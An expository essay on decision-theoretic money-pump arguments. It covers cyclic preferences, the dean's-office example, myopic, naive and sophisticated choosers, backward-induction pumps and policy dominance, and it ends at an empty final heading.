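# Money pumps and policies: why accepting trades one at a time can be exploited, and what choosing a policy once changes

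## What is a money pump?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for a thing they could have kept for free, even though each trade looked like an improvement at the time. Decision theorists, who study how to choose rationally given one's wants and beliefs, use money pumps to test preferences. They argue that something is wrong with a set of preferences if it would lead someone through such a series. The argument is decades old, and philosophers still dispute it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the person judges each trade as it arrives or decides at the start how to respond to all of them.

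The usual example is set in a dean's office in 1955, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) tells it roughly as follows. A university has offered a scholar a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The scholar prefers A to B, because the higher rank makes up for slightly lower pay, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the scholar prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay is enough to outweigh rank.

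The dean offers to swap C for A at a price of $20, and the scholar accepts. The dean then offers B, which the scholar prefers to C, and the scholar pays another $20. Finally, the dean offers A, which the scholar prefers to B, and the scholar pays $20 more. After three trades, the scholar has the full professorship again, on the same terms as before, but has lost $60. The dean then starts offering C again.

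Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the original story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their version, a "cynical department head" charges Mr. S. $25 a trade to move from the assistant professorship to the associate one and then to the full one. The story ends when the department head offers him the assistant professorship again, so Mr. S. has lost $50 but has not yet bought back the job he started from. Their main complaint about him was that whichever of the three jobs he picks, he prefers another, so his preferences cannot guide a choice among them. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept, though later writers usually read the story that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the basic idea further back, to Frank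 Ramsey's work in the 1920s on people whose preferences and beliefs would make them buy a bet that loses whatever happens.

### The standard three-trade pump

Decision theorists write A ≻ B when an agent (whoever is doing the choosing) strictly prefers A to B, which rules out finding them equally good. The scholar's preferences then look like this:

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A

Preferences that run in a circle are called cyclic, and each preference in the circle can have a sensible reason behind it. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter coffee. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*,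 expects such cycles wherever people compare options two at a time and in several respects.

An agent with cyclic preferences who starts with A can then go through these trades:

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Preference behind the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A |
| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C |
| 3 | B | A− | A− ≻ B |

The minus sign marks a souring, Gustafsson's term for an option that is just like the original except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. Here A− is the full professorship with some of the scholar's money gone. In this simplified version the agent pays only at the last trade, whereas the dean charges for every trade. Neither the number of payments nor their size matters, since the argument requires only that the agent paid something for what was free.

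The cycle includes A ≻ B, but the pump needs the preference in the last row, A− ≻ B. Gustafsson therefore assumes that strictly preferring X to Y means preferring it by some margin, so that there is some souring X− for which X ≻ X− ≻ Y. For example, the scholar prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and would still prefer it after paying $20, though perhaps not after paying $2,000. Without this assumption, an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid the pump by never preferring to pay for anything.

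The assumption can fail if someone cares only about things that come in smallest units, such as whole cents, and prefers X to Y by exactly one unit, because no payment is smaller than that difference. Gustafsson solves this by replacing the certain payment with a small probability of losing a cent. The exploiter then gains only sometimes, but still risks nothing. The payment also doesn't have to be money. A person who does not care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so an exploiter would have to take something that person values.

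Keeping the pump running takes stronger assumptions than running it once. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each swap among three stamps. After every three swaps, she has her first stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. This can go on forever only if she would always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already spent, and a collector down to her last few coins might well stop. Rabinowicz's version takes a small payment at each of three trades, so it requires only that the preferences survive three payments. The version in the table requires even less, one margin at one trade, so it is the safest to argue from.

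### Trees, policies and dominance

A prospect is what an option offers, described as outcomes with their probabilities. Contract A is the simplest kind of prospect, a sure outcome. A contract that paid $5,000 or $7,000 on the toss of a coin would also be a prospect.

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face, in order, and any chance events between them. Each point of choice is a node. The tree for the standard pump has three nodes and no chance events. Keeping the current item at any node ends the trading. At the first node, the scholar either keeps A or trades it for C. At the second, the scholar either keeps C or trades it for B. At the third, the scholar either keeps B or pays for A−.

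A policy answers the whole tree in advance. It is a list with one answer for every offer the agent might meet: yes to C, yes to B, no to A−, for instance. (Many authors say "plan" or "strategy" for the same thing.) Three offers with two possible answers each make eight lists, but because a refusal ends the trading here, the lists come down to four different ways of behaving:

| Policy | What the agent ends with |
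|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | A |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | C |
| Accept two, refuse the third | B |
| Accept all three | A− |

One policy dominates another when it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Refusing the first offer dominates accepting all three, because both policies end with the full professorship but accepting all three also involves a payment. Nothing in this tree depends on chance, so there is only one circumstance to check.

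That verdict does not depend on the cycle. Anyone who cares about money can see that A is better than A− without weighing rank against salary. In a loose sense every policy in the table loses to some other, since the scholar prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, but those preferences compare different jobs, and one can argue about whether the scholar ranks them sensibly. Trees with chance events need more care, because one policy can then do better than another in some circumstances and worse in others.

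### From the pump to the argument

Rabinowicz separates two claims that people often run together. The first is that an exploiter can use an agent with cyclic preferences as a money pump, and the second is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. He accepts the first but doubts the second, because preferences can have good grounds as well as bad consequences. The coffee drinker has a reason for each comparison, and Rabinowicz thinks the prospect of being exploited may not be enough to cancel those reasons.

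The money-pump argument is the step from the one claim to the other. Besides the assumption about margins, it needs these premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- The agent knows from the start which offers will come.
- If certain preferences force such a loss in any possible situation, they are faulty in every situation.

As Gustafsson states it, the rule against paying applies when one of the agent's available policies amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. It forbids only choosing another policy that leads to a souring of what the agent would have had by walking away. A scholar who starts with A breaks this rule by ending with A−, but not by ending with B, even with regrets, because B is a different job.

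The premise about possible situations answers the most natural complaint, that hardly anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson thinks there is no rational luck, so two people with the same preferences are equally rational even if one of them works for an honest dean. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis making a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. For Lewis, the trouble is that a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He wrote that there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" about, and that one can always refuse to deal with them. On this reading, the lost money is a symptom of the fault, which would exist even if no money were lost.

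Some ways of escaping the pump therefore don't count against the argument. If the scholar sees what the dean is doing and stops preferring C to A, the dean makes no more money. But the scholar has then given up the cycle, which is the change the argument supports.

Levy himself thinks the argument fails. He borrows from John Broome the case of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, because staying home looks cowardly when the alternative is the mountains. If offered all three at once, Maurice can happily go to Rome. Levy grants that Maurice has no real cycle, since staying home when he could have climbed is a different option from staying home when he could have seen Rome. But he thinks that even when options can't be redescribed this way, how someone ranks them in pairs need not settle what they prefer among all three. This is a fair objection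 to Davidson and colleagues' complaint that Mr. S. could not choose sensibly among the three jobs, but it has less force against the money pump. As Rabinowicz notes, an agent may know exactly what to pick from the full set and still lose money, because the exploiter only offers two options at a time.

The premise about knowledge is needed because people who know more than their opponents can profit from them, however rational the opponents are. A buyer who overpays for a house because the seller hid the damp has made no mistake in reasoning. Rabinowicz therefore argues that a loss counts against the agent's preferences only if it is a loss by the agent's own standards and on the information the agent has. If the exploiter has a plan, the agent must know it.

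Many versions of the story don't say that the agent knows the offers in advance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex owns one of three types of computer and has $100 to spend. He has cyclic preferences over the types, pays a dollar for each of three swaps, and ends with the type he started with and $97. But he doesn't know the offers are coming, so a defender could blame the $3 loss on surprise. The same defense is open to the scholar in the dean's office, because the dean offers him contract C without telling him that B and then A will follow. The scholar's story shows how a pump works, but to make it an argument against his preferences, the dean would have to announce all three offers before the scholar paid the first $20.

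That repair creates another difficulty, because an agent who knows what is coming can look ahead and refuse. Looking ahead saves the agent in the three-trade tree above, but Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both describe other arrangements of offers that exploit agents who look ahead.

### Judging a trade and judging a policy

The scholar in the dean's office compares C with A, then B with C, then A− with B, takes the preferred contract each time, and ends up with a loss. Action-level choice means deciding at each node by comparing only the outcomes that can still be reached from there. The scholar practises its crudest form, which Gustafsson calls myopic, by treating each trade as if it were the only one. A more careful agent could predict its own later choices and still be choosing at the action level, because at each node it would consider only what is best from there on.

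Policy-level choice compares whole policies once, at the start, and then carries out the chosen one. The scholar therefore compares all four endings, A, C, B and A−. Because the scholar prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, it is still not obvious which of those three to aim for. Gustafsson considers a rule for such cases that permits any of the three but excludes A−, because the scholar prefers A both to A− and to every ending they like less than A−. A scholar who decides trade by trade never gets to choose between A and A−, because by the time the dean offers A−, contract A is no longer available for free and the only alternative is B.

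## Why does choosing one trade at a time lead to a loss, even with foresight?

Suppose the dean announces the three offers of the standard pump at the start and says he will stop as soon as the scholar refuses one. The scholar still decides on each offer as it comes, but can now do so with more or less foresight. Decision theorists distinguish myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers.

The announcement makes no difference to a myopic scholar, who knows about the later offers but still treats each trade as if it were the only one. The scholar therefore accepts all three trades and ends with A−.

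At each node of the tree, a naive chooser considers all the endings it could still reach, picks one that is worth choosing from among them, and takes the next step towards it. It doesn't consider whether it will take the remaining steps. For example, someone is naive in this sense if they buy a large box of chocolates planning to eat one a day, when they have always finished previous boxes by the end of the weekend.

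At the first node the naive scholar can reach A, B, C and A−. The rule Gustafsson considers for such cases permits aiming for A, B or C, so the scholar may aim for B, planning to accept two offers and refuse the third. But when the dean makes the third offer, the scholar chooses again, and only B and A− are still within reach. The rule excluded A− at the start only because A was available. With A gone, the scholar prefers A− to B, and so accepts the third offer and pays.

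The plan already has a problem one step earlier. Once the scholar has swapped A for C, the remaining endings are C, B and A−. Someone who prefers C to A presumably also prefers C to A−. If the scholar does, these endings form their own cycle (C ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C), and the same rule now permits all three, including the one it previously ruled out.

Still, a naive scholar doesn't have to lose. Keeping A was also a permitted aim, and a scholar who chose it would have refused the first offer and stopped there. The standard pump always works on a myopic chooser, but it works on a naive one only if that chooser aims for B or changes aim partway through.

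### How looking ahead stops the standard pump

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that an agent who sees where the trades are going can simply stop trading. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," he wrote, as quoted by Rabinowicz. Thomas Schwartz made a similar objection that year, as did Philippe Mongin later. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that the pump works only on shortsighted choosers, and Rabinowicz took the same view in 1995. Rabinowicz's later paper *Money Pump with Foresight* calls this the modern view, as opposed to the orthodox view that anyone with cyclic preferences is exploitable.

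Rabinowicz makes the objection precise with backward induction. An agent who uses this method predicts its choices at the last nodes first, and then uses those predictions to decide at earlier nodes. Decision theorists call such an agent a sophisticated chooser. In the standard pump, the scholar's reasoning starts at node 3 and works back:

| Node | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | The scholar's choice |
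|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A− | B | Accept, because A− ≻ B |
| 2 | A−, through the trade at node 3 | C | Refuse, because C ≻ A− |
| 1 | C, through the refusal at node 2 | A | Accept, because C ≻ A |

The sophisticated scholar therefore trades once and stops. They leave with the assistant professorship, which they prefer to their original contract, and the dean has not sold them anything they already had.

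In Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump*, an ice-cream buyer called Jones, who has a pint of vanilla and cyclic preferences over flavors, raises the foresight objection. She reasons that if she starts trading, she will end up with the same pint and less money, so she should refuse the first trade. But that assumes she would accept every later offer, and someone who looks ahead wouldn't. Such a person can rely on refusing the second trade, so taking the first is safe.

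The table also assumes that the scholar prefers C to A−. Rabinowicz checks the case where they don't, and the scholar still escapes the pump. They would accept at nodes 2 and 3, so they see at node 1 that accepting the first offer leads to A−. Since they prefer A to A−, they refuse the offer and keep A.

Rabinowicz shows that the same holds for cycles of any length and pumps with any number of rounds. At every node the agent can keep what it has by refusing, and it correctly predicts where accepting would lead. It will therefore start trading only if it prefers the predicted outcome to what it has, and an agent that cares about money does not prefer A− to A.

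### An exploiter who keeps asking

The sophisticated scholar escapes only because the dean stops offering trades once the scholar refuses. In 1997, Rabinowicz discovered that an exploiter who keeps offering trades after being refused can pump an agent who uses backward induction.

Suppose the dean will visit the scholar exactly three times. If the scholar refuses an offer, the dean makes the same offer on his next visit. If the scholar accepts, the dean moves on to the next offer in the cycle. The scholar's final contract depends only on how many times they accept. If they never accept, they keep A. Accepting once gives them C, accepting twice gives them B, and accepting all three times gives them A−.

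The dean makes no more offers after the third visit, so the scholar accepts whatever contract is offered then, because they prefer it to the one they hold. They take C if they hold A, B if they hold C, or A− if they hold B.

On the second visit, the scholar knows that they will say yes on the third. If they hold C, saying yes now will lead to A− and saying no will lead to B, so they say yes. If they still hold A, saying yes will lead to B and saying no will lead to C, so they also say yes.

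On the first visit, the scholar therefore knows that they will accept two later offers whatever they do now. Saying yes leads to A− and saying no leads to B. The scholar prefers A− to B, so they say yes and end up paying for the full professorship they had at the start.

The scholar correctly foresees the loss and still accepts the first offer, because refusing it would not save contract A. They know that if they refused, they would accept two more trades and end up with B.

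Rabinowicz proves that the money pump works against an agent with foresight for any number of options and visits, as long as the small payments never reverse a preference. At each visit, the agent expects to accept every later offer, so accepting now moves the final result one step further around the cycle. The agent always prefers the option one step further on, so it accepts.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

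This argument assumes that backward induction still works after an irrational choice. To decide on the first visit, the scholar has to predict what they would do on the second visit if they still held A. But they would still hold A only if they had refused the first offer, which they should accept according to backward induction. It is unclear why someone who has just chosen irrationally should trust themselves to choose rationally from then on. Ken Binmore and several other theorists raised this problem for backward induction in the late 1980s.

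Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the repeated-offers pump. Suppose the scholar thinks that accepting the first trade would be a mistake, and that they would then make further mistakes, refusing both later offers and ending with C. They also think that if they refused the first offer, they would choose rationally afterward, accepting the next two and ending with B. Since they prefer B to C, they refuse the first offer, and the dean gets no money from them.

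These predictions are consistent. If the scholar is right about what would follow the first trade, then accepting it is irrational, so the predicted blunders would happen only after an irrational choice. The scholar never accepts the trade, and so never finds out whether the blunders would have happened. Ruling out this reasoning would require claiming that rational people must keep trusting their own rationality even after they have acted irrationally. Gustafsson finds that claim implausible, which seems right.

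Rabinowicz's partial answer was that, if a pump is short, an agent who starts with a firm belief in its own commitment to backward induction can dismiss a lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replies that this doesn't help agents who believe this less firmly. He adds that if someone has refused twice and still holds the item they started with, two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence, and they might more reasonably conclude that they tend to choose badly.

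Dougherty also says that Rabinowicz made a slip in writing that only the final node of the short pump comes after a violation of backward induction. That would be false of the repeated-offers pump, as Dougherty says, but Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, where it is true. Dougherty's main point still holds, because the repeated-offers pump does need the agent to trust itself after a mistake.

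### Paying at once

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by changing what ends the trading. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent keeps A until it accepts an offer, which ends the trading. If it refuses, it gets the next offer. The offers also come in the opposite order from the standard pump, with A− first, then B, then C.

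The dean might ask the scholar for $20 and promise that if they pay, they can keep the full professorship and he will never bother them again. If they refuse, he will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, he will offer to swap it for the assistant professorship. A scholar who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

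| Node | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | The scholar's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | Accept, because C ≻ A |
| 2 | B | C, through the trade at node 3 | Accept, because B ≻ C |
| 1 | A− | B, through the trade at node 2 | Accept, because A− ≻ B |

So the scholar pays immediately. Taken by itself, the first offer is absurd, since the dean asks for $20 and gives nothing in return. But the scholar expects that if they refuse, their own later choices will leave them an associate professor, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less.

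The pump also works for longer cycles. The exploiter first asks the agent to pay to keep what it has, then offers each of the other options in the order of the cycle.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a tree like this BI-terminating, which means that every choice recommended by backward induction ends the decision problem. In such a tree, one can defend backward induction's advice with a weaker assumption: the scholar needs to stay rational, and to trust their own rationality, only at nodes they can reach through rational choices. The worry about trust therefore doesn't apply at nodes 2 and 3, which the scholar can reach only by refusing to pay, against that advice.

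The defense is a proof by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse to pay at node 1. The scholar then reaches node 2 still rational and still trusting their own rationality. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B there. The scholar would then reach node 3 still rational, and at node 2 they can predict that they would take C at node 3. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B is not rational, and a scholar who reached node 2 rationally would take B. At node 1 they can predict this, and they prefer A− to B, so refusing to pay is not rational either. This contradicts the first supposition, so the scholar has to pay.

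Gustafsson and Rabinowicz see no contradiction in supposing that paying is rational, so the scholar may have a rational option. Paying is plainly rational for someone who expects to take B if they don't pay.

The proof for the upfront pump doesn't work for repeated offers. Suppose it would be rational to refuse the dean's first repeated offer. The scholar would then accept the next two offers and end with B. A contradiction would require showing that accepting the first offer leads to A−, which the scholar prefers to B. But if accepting is irrational, the assumption about trust no longer covers what the scholar does next, and they might end with C. The upfront pump avoids this problem because no choices follow the payment.

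*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) came close to this result. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe its set-up, an agent starts with A and can trade through B and C to A+, which is A with some extra money. The agent still prefers C to A+, so it would refuse the last trade. Foreseeing this, it would stop at B rather than go on to C, and it therefore refuses to trade at all and keeps A. It misses a free gain but loses nothing. Rabinowicz believed at the time that exploitation would need a tree that was not BI-terminating, but the upfront pump showed that he was wrong.

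### Who gets caught, and for how much

Oddly, only the scholar who looks ahead loses money in the upfront pump. A myopic scholar refuses to pay at node 1 because A is better than A−, then refuses to swap A for B, and finally swaps A for C. A naive scholar also refuses to pay, since A− is never a sensible aim while A is available, and ends with B or C.

| Chooser | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
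|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | A− | C |
| Naive | A, C or A− | C, B or A− | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A− | A− |

Foresight therefore protects the scholar from one arrangement of offers but exposes them to another. A dean who knew the scholar's preferences but not how they made decisions would do best to make repeated offers, because both a myopic scholar and a sophisticated one are certain to lose from them, at least if the sophisticated one never doubts their own rationality.

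Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version of the upfront pump that takes more than $1,000,000 from the agent. The exploiter begins by asking for $1,000,000.02 to let the agent keep A. If the agent refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on. He lowers the price by a cent each time, through about 100 million offers, until he offers C for one cent. If the agent refuses that too, it keeps A for free.

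Backward induction starts with the last and cheapest offer. The agent would pay one cent for C rather than keep A, two cents for B rather than one for C, and three cents for A rather than two for B. At every step up the list, it prefers to pay one more cent for the next option in the cycle. It therefore accepts the first offer and pays a little more than a million dollars for A, which it already had.

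The larger loss, like that of the stamp collector who keeps paying for swaps, depends on a stronger assumption. A one-cent difference in cost must never outweigh the agent's preference between two neighboring options, however much both cost.

### Is the scholar to blame for paying?

One objection to the upfront pump is that the scholar does nothing wrong by paying. They can't keep A just by refusing at node 1, because they can't make their later self refuse B and C. If they can't keep A, the objection goes, it is unfair to criticize them for failing to keep it.

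Gustafsson agrees that paying is a rational choice for someone with these preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they are why the scholar can't count on keeping A. A scholar who preferred A to both B and C would turn down C at node 3 and B at node 2. They could foresee this at node 1, so they would keep their $20.

Another objection is that A− may not fully describe what the scholar gets. The scholar prefers A− to B, but they might still prefer B to the more specific outcome of having the full professorship after paying for it when they could have kept it for free. If so, they would refuse to pay at node 1 without having to give up any preference in the original cycle.

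Gustafsson replies that without limits on redescribing outcomes like this, any sequence of choices could count as rational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when one could have kept A".

Gustafsson accepts that people may care about whether staying at home makes them cowards, and a proud scholar could similarly claim to care about being made a fool of by the dean. But the scholar would need to show that they care about the humiliation itself and aren't just redescribing the outcome to get out of trouble.

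### Pumps without backward induction

Some philosophers have tried to build a pump that does not use backward induction. In Dougherty's version, Jones has one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much ice cream she already has. An ice-cream seller called Mr Whippee announces that he will offer her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and some money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and finally a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Because Jones starts with a pint of each flavour, she can accept or refuse each trade regardless of what she does about the others.

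For the first trade, her options look like this:

| What Jones does later | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses the first trade |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both later trades | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
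| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives Jones one more pint of strawberry in exchange for a pint of vanilla and some money. She prefers the strawberry, so she is better off accepting, whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to the other two trades, so she accepts all three and goes home with the three pints she started with and less money.

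Accepting is the better choice for each trade taken separately, but accepting all three leaves Jones worse off than refusing all three. She does not need to predict her own choices to reach this result, so it doesn't matter whether she trusts herself.

Dougherty acknowledges that his argument works only if Jones's preferences between flavors stay the same however many pints of each she has. He imagines Smith, who has cyclic preferences over single pints but stops having them when he owns at least two. The argument doesn't work against Smith, although his preferences seem irrational too. It doesn't work against the scholar either, because he can hold only one job at a time.

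The argument also requires that Jones's choices don't influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare accepting all the trades with refusing them all, and she would refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices don't change her later preferences and that she bases her choices only on those preferences.

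Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, pointing out that an early choice could damage her later rationality, so that she refused trades precisely because she preferred to accept them. This behavior is far-fetched, but anyone who rejects the repeated-offers pump because people may choose badly after a mistake has to take the same possibility seriously here.

John Cantwell proposed a different pump, in which the agent first picks one of three branches. The first leads to a choice between A− and B, the second between B− and C, and the third between C− and A. The agent prefers the soured option in each pair, so whichever branch it picks, it pays for something that another branch offered for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this is not clearly exploitation, because an agent that starts with A may end with C−, which it prefers to A, and the exploiter may have to give up something valuable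 to collect the payment.

### Avoiding bad endings

Arif Ahmed has suggested that an agent with cyclic preferences could protect itself by self-regulation. A self-regulating agent considers where each option might lead if it chose rationally from then on. Whenever it can, the agent avoids options that might lead to an ending it would never have picked from the full list of endings.

In the upfront pump, by this reasoning, the scholar should refuse to pay. Paying leads straight to A−, which they would never pick from a list that also contained A, B and C. Refusing leads to B, an acceptable ending, so the scholar takes the associate professorship and keeps the $20.

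Gustafsson traces a similar idea to Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001), which showed that behavior can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies. A self-regulating scholar refuses A− and ends up with B, despite preferring A− to B and knowing that the choice is between those two. Gustafsson concludes that this is irrational, even though the dean gets nothing.

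This reply loses some of the money-pump argument's appeal, which came from ending in a loss that anyone could recognize. Here the scholar loses no money. They are accused instead of choosing the wrong one of two endings, but a self-regulating scholar doesn't accept that those two endings are all that matters.

Gustafsson therefore also builds a pump that takes money from self-regulating agents. Suppose the dean is about to draw one of the three contracts for the scholar, each with an equal chance. The scholar can pay $20 now to keep whichever contract is drawn, and the dean will make no further offers. If the scholar refuses, the dean will draw a contract and then offer to swap it for another for $40. He will offer C if he drew A, A if he drew B, and B if he drew C.

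If the scholar's preferences still hold after a $40 payment, the scholar will accept the swap every time. Refusing to pay $20 now therefore leads to an equal chance of each job and a $40 loss, while paying leads to the same chances and a $20 loss. Any sensible person would rather lose $20 than $40, so the scholar pays $20 to keep a draw they already had for free. Self-regulation doesn't prevent this, because it forbids bad endings only when the agent can avoid them, and the scholar would never have picked either of these prospects from a full list that included the free draw.

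This second reply is stronger because it restores the loss. It makes every option at the first node lead to a bad ending, so a rule for avoiding bad endings cannot prevent one.

### What the scholar leaves out at the last trade

At the final trade, myopic, naive, sophisticated and self-regulating choosers all rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach, so options the agent has already passed up make no difference.

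This is why the scholar compares A− only with B at the last node of the standard pump, and ignores having once held A for free. The same thing happens on the dean's third visit in the repeated-offers pump.

In the upfront pump, A is ruled out for a different reason. The scholar could keep A for free at node 3 by refusing C. But separability requires them to compare only A with C, regardless of whether they turned down A− and B to get there or whether keeping A would have made those refusals worthwhile. They prefer C to A, so they would take C. Because they can predict this at node 1, they can't count on keeping A, so they compare only A− with B.

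Looking further ahead won't change that comparison, because the scholar's prediction is already correct. To keep the full professorship for free, they would have to turn down C at node 3 despite preferring it to A. They could do that only by giving weight to something that separability excludes, such as an initial decision to refuse all three offers.

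## When is a policy that can be pumped dominated?

Every pump that works on the scholar ends with A−, the full professorship with some of their money gone. If the scholar knows which offers are coming, and there are finitely many of them, a short proof shows that another policy dominates the pumped one:

1. If the tree contains no chance events, each policy leads to exactly one ending. To find it, start at the first node and follow the policy's answers until the tree runs out.
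2. The pumped policy leads to A−.
3. Refusing every offer leads to A, because the dean can't swap a contract without the scholar's consent.
4. A− is a souring of A, so refusing every offer does better in the only circumstance there is.

None of these steps uses the scholar's preferences among the three jobs. Step 4 requires only that an agent always prefer an option to any souring of it, which *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) calls the Souring Principle.

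*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes strategies that involve a money pump as "clearly instances of dominated strategies." That is true in the dean's office only because of step 3. If the dean took $20 from everyone who came to see him, no policy would end with A, and A− would be the best outcome any scholar could get with that job.

The policy of refusing everything also has to be available. Gustafsson counts a policy as available if the agent can follow it intentionally, meaning that at each node the agent reaches, the agent intends to give the policy's answers there and at every later node. He stipulates that every policy in his trees is available in this sense. Someone who thinks the scholar in the upfront pump can't count on refusing everything will deny that anything dominates paying.

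Even where the proof works, it doesn't yet show that the scholar's preferences are to blame, because every set of preferences might lead to a dominated policy in some tree. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that an argument from money pumps needs a companion result showing that suitable preferences never do.

For finite trees without chance events, the companion result is easy to prove. Suppose an agent ranks all the endings in a single order, possibly with ties, and uses backward induction. At every node, it heads for the highest-ranked ending it can still reach, so it finishes with an ending that nothing else in the tree outranks. If A is in the tree, that ending can't be A−, so no arrangement of offers will make this agent pay to keep A.

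### Trees with chance events

When a tree includes chance events, a policy can lead to different endings, so policies have to be compared separately in each state of nature. Gustafsson uses this term for a description of the world that specifies everything the agent is unsure about except what the agent will choose. Within any one state, each policy again has only one ending.

Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009) distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to its original situation, with every lottery still to be drawn, so the exploiter can begin again. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, but some lotteries may have paid out in the meantime. Armstrong's exploiter charges for at least one of the trades, so the agent is poorer either way. A weak pump is enough for dominance if, in every state, it leaves the agent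 with a souring of what refusing would have given it.

Gustafsson's pump against self-regulating agents is a good test. The scholar can pay $20 to keep a randomly drawn contract, or wait and be offered a swap for $40.

| Policy | Dean draws A | Dean draws B | Dean draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | A | B | C |
| Pay $20 at once | A, less $20 | B, less $20 | C, less $20 |
| Refuse at first, then swap | C, less $40 | A, less $40 | B, less $40 |

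Refusing everything dominates paying $20. Whichever contract the dean draws, the scholar gets the same job and keeps the money.

In the last row, the scholar prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, even after paying $40. So in every column, the scholar prefers the result of swapping to the result of refusing everything. If we judge the results by those preferences, swapping dominates refusing. But swapping gives the scholar exactly the same chance of each job as refusing does, and costs $40.

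Gustafsson gets a more sensible verdict by pairing equally likely circumstances. He compares C less $40, which the scholar gets by swapping when the dean draws A, with C less $20, which they get by paying at once when the dean draws C. Each outcome of the swapping policy is then paired with an outcome of paying at once that has the same job and costs less. The example also shows that, for an agent with cyclic preferences, whether a policy is dominated depends heavily on what "does better" means in the definition of dominance.

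### Worse, or only less preferred

In the stricter sense, a policy is dominated if it is worse than another in some respect and better in none. This fits Dougherty's description of a money pump as leaving someone "financially worse off and better off in no respect." In a looser sense, a policy is dominated if the agent prefers some other available policy to it.

An agent with a single ranking can always avoid policies that are dominated in the looser sense, by choosing one from the top. An agent with cyclic preferences may not be able to. John Cantwell's pump, which Gustafsson calls the Three-Way Money Pump, shows this most clearly. Its three branches lead to six possible endings:

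| Ending | An ending the scholar prefers to it | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| A− | A | Money only |
| B− | B | Money only |
| C− | C | Money only |
| A | C− | The job, and money |
| B | A− | The job, and money |
| C | B− | The job, and money |

For every ending, there is another that the scholar prefers, so in the looser sense every policy in this tree is dominated. One can treat this as an objection to cyclic preferences, as Davidson and colleagues did in their Mr. S example. Levy discusses a similar argument by Gustafsson, in which someone with cyclic preferences chooses once from all three options, without any trades. But the looser sense doesn't help explain what is wrong with being pumped, because it applies to keeping A for free as well as to paying for it.

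In the stricter sense, only the policies that end with A−, B− or C− are dominated, because the scholar could have had the same job without paying. The other three policies involve a choice between rank and salary, and the proof does not rule them out.

Even in the stricter sense, a policy can be dominated without being exploited. A scholar who starts with A and ends with B− has a dominated policy, because another branch would have given them B for free. But this isn't clearly exploitation, because the exploiter gave up contract B. Gustafsson thinks that giving an exploiter something for nothing is a separate worry from the fact that another sequence of choices would have turned out better. Without chance events, every exploited policy is dominated in the stricter sense, and every policy dominated in that sense is less preferred than some other policy. Neither converse holds.

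### Not knowing which offers will come

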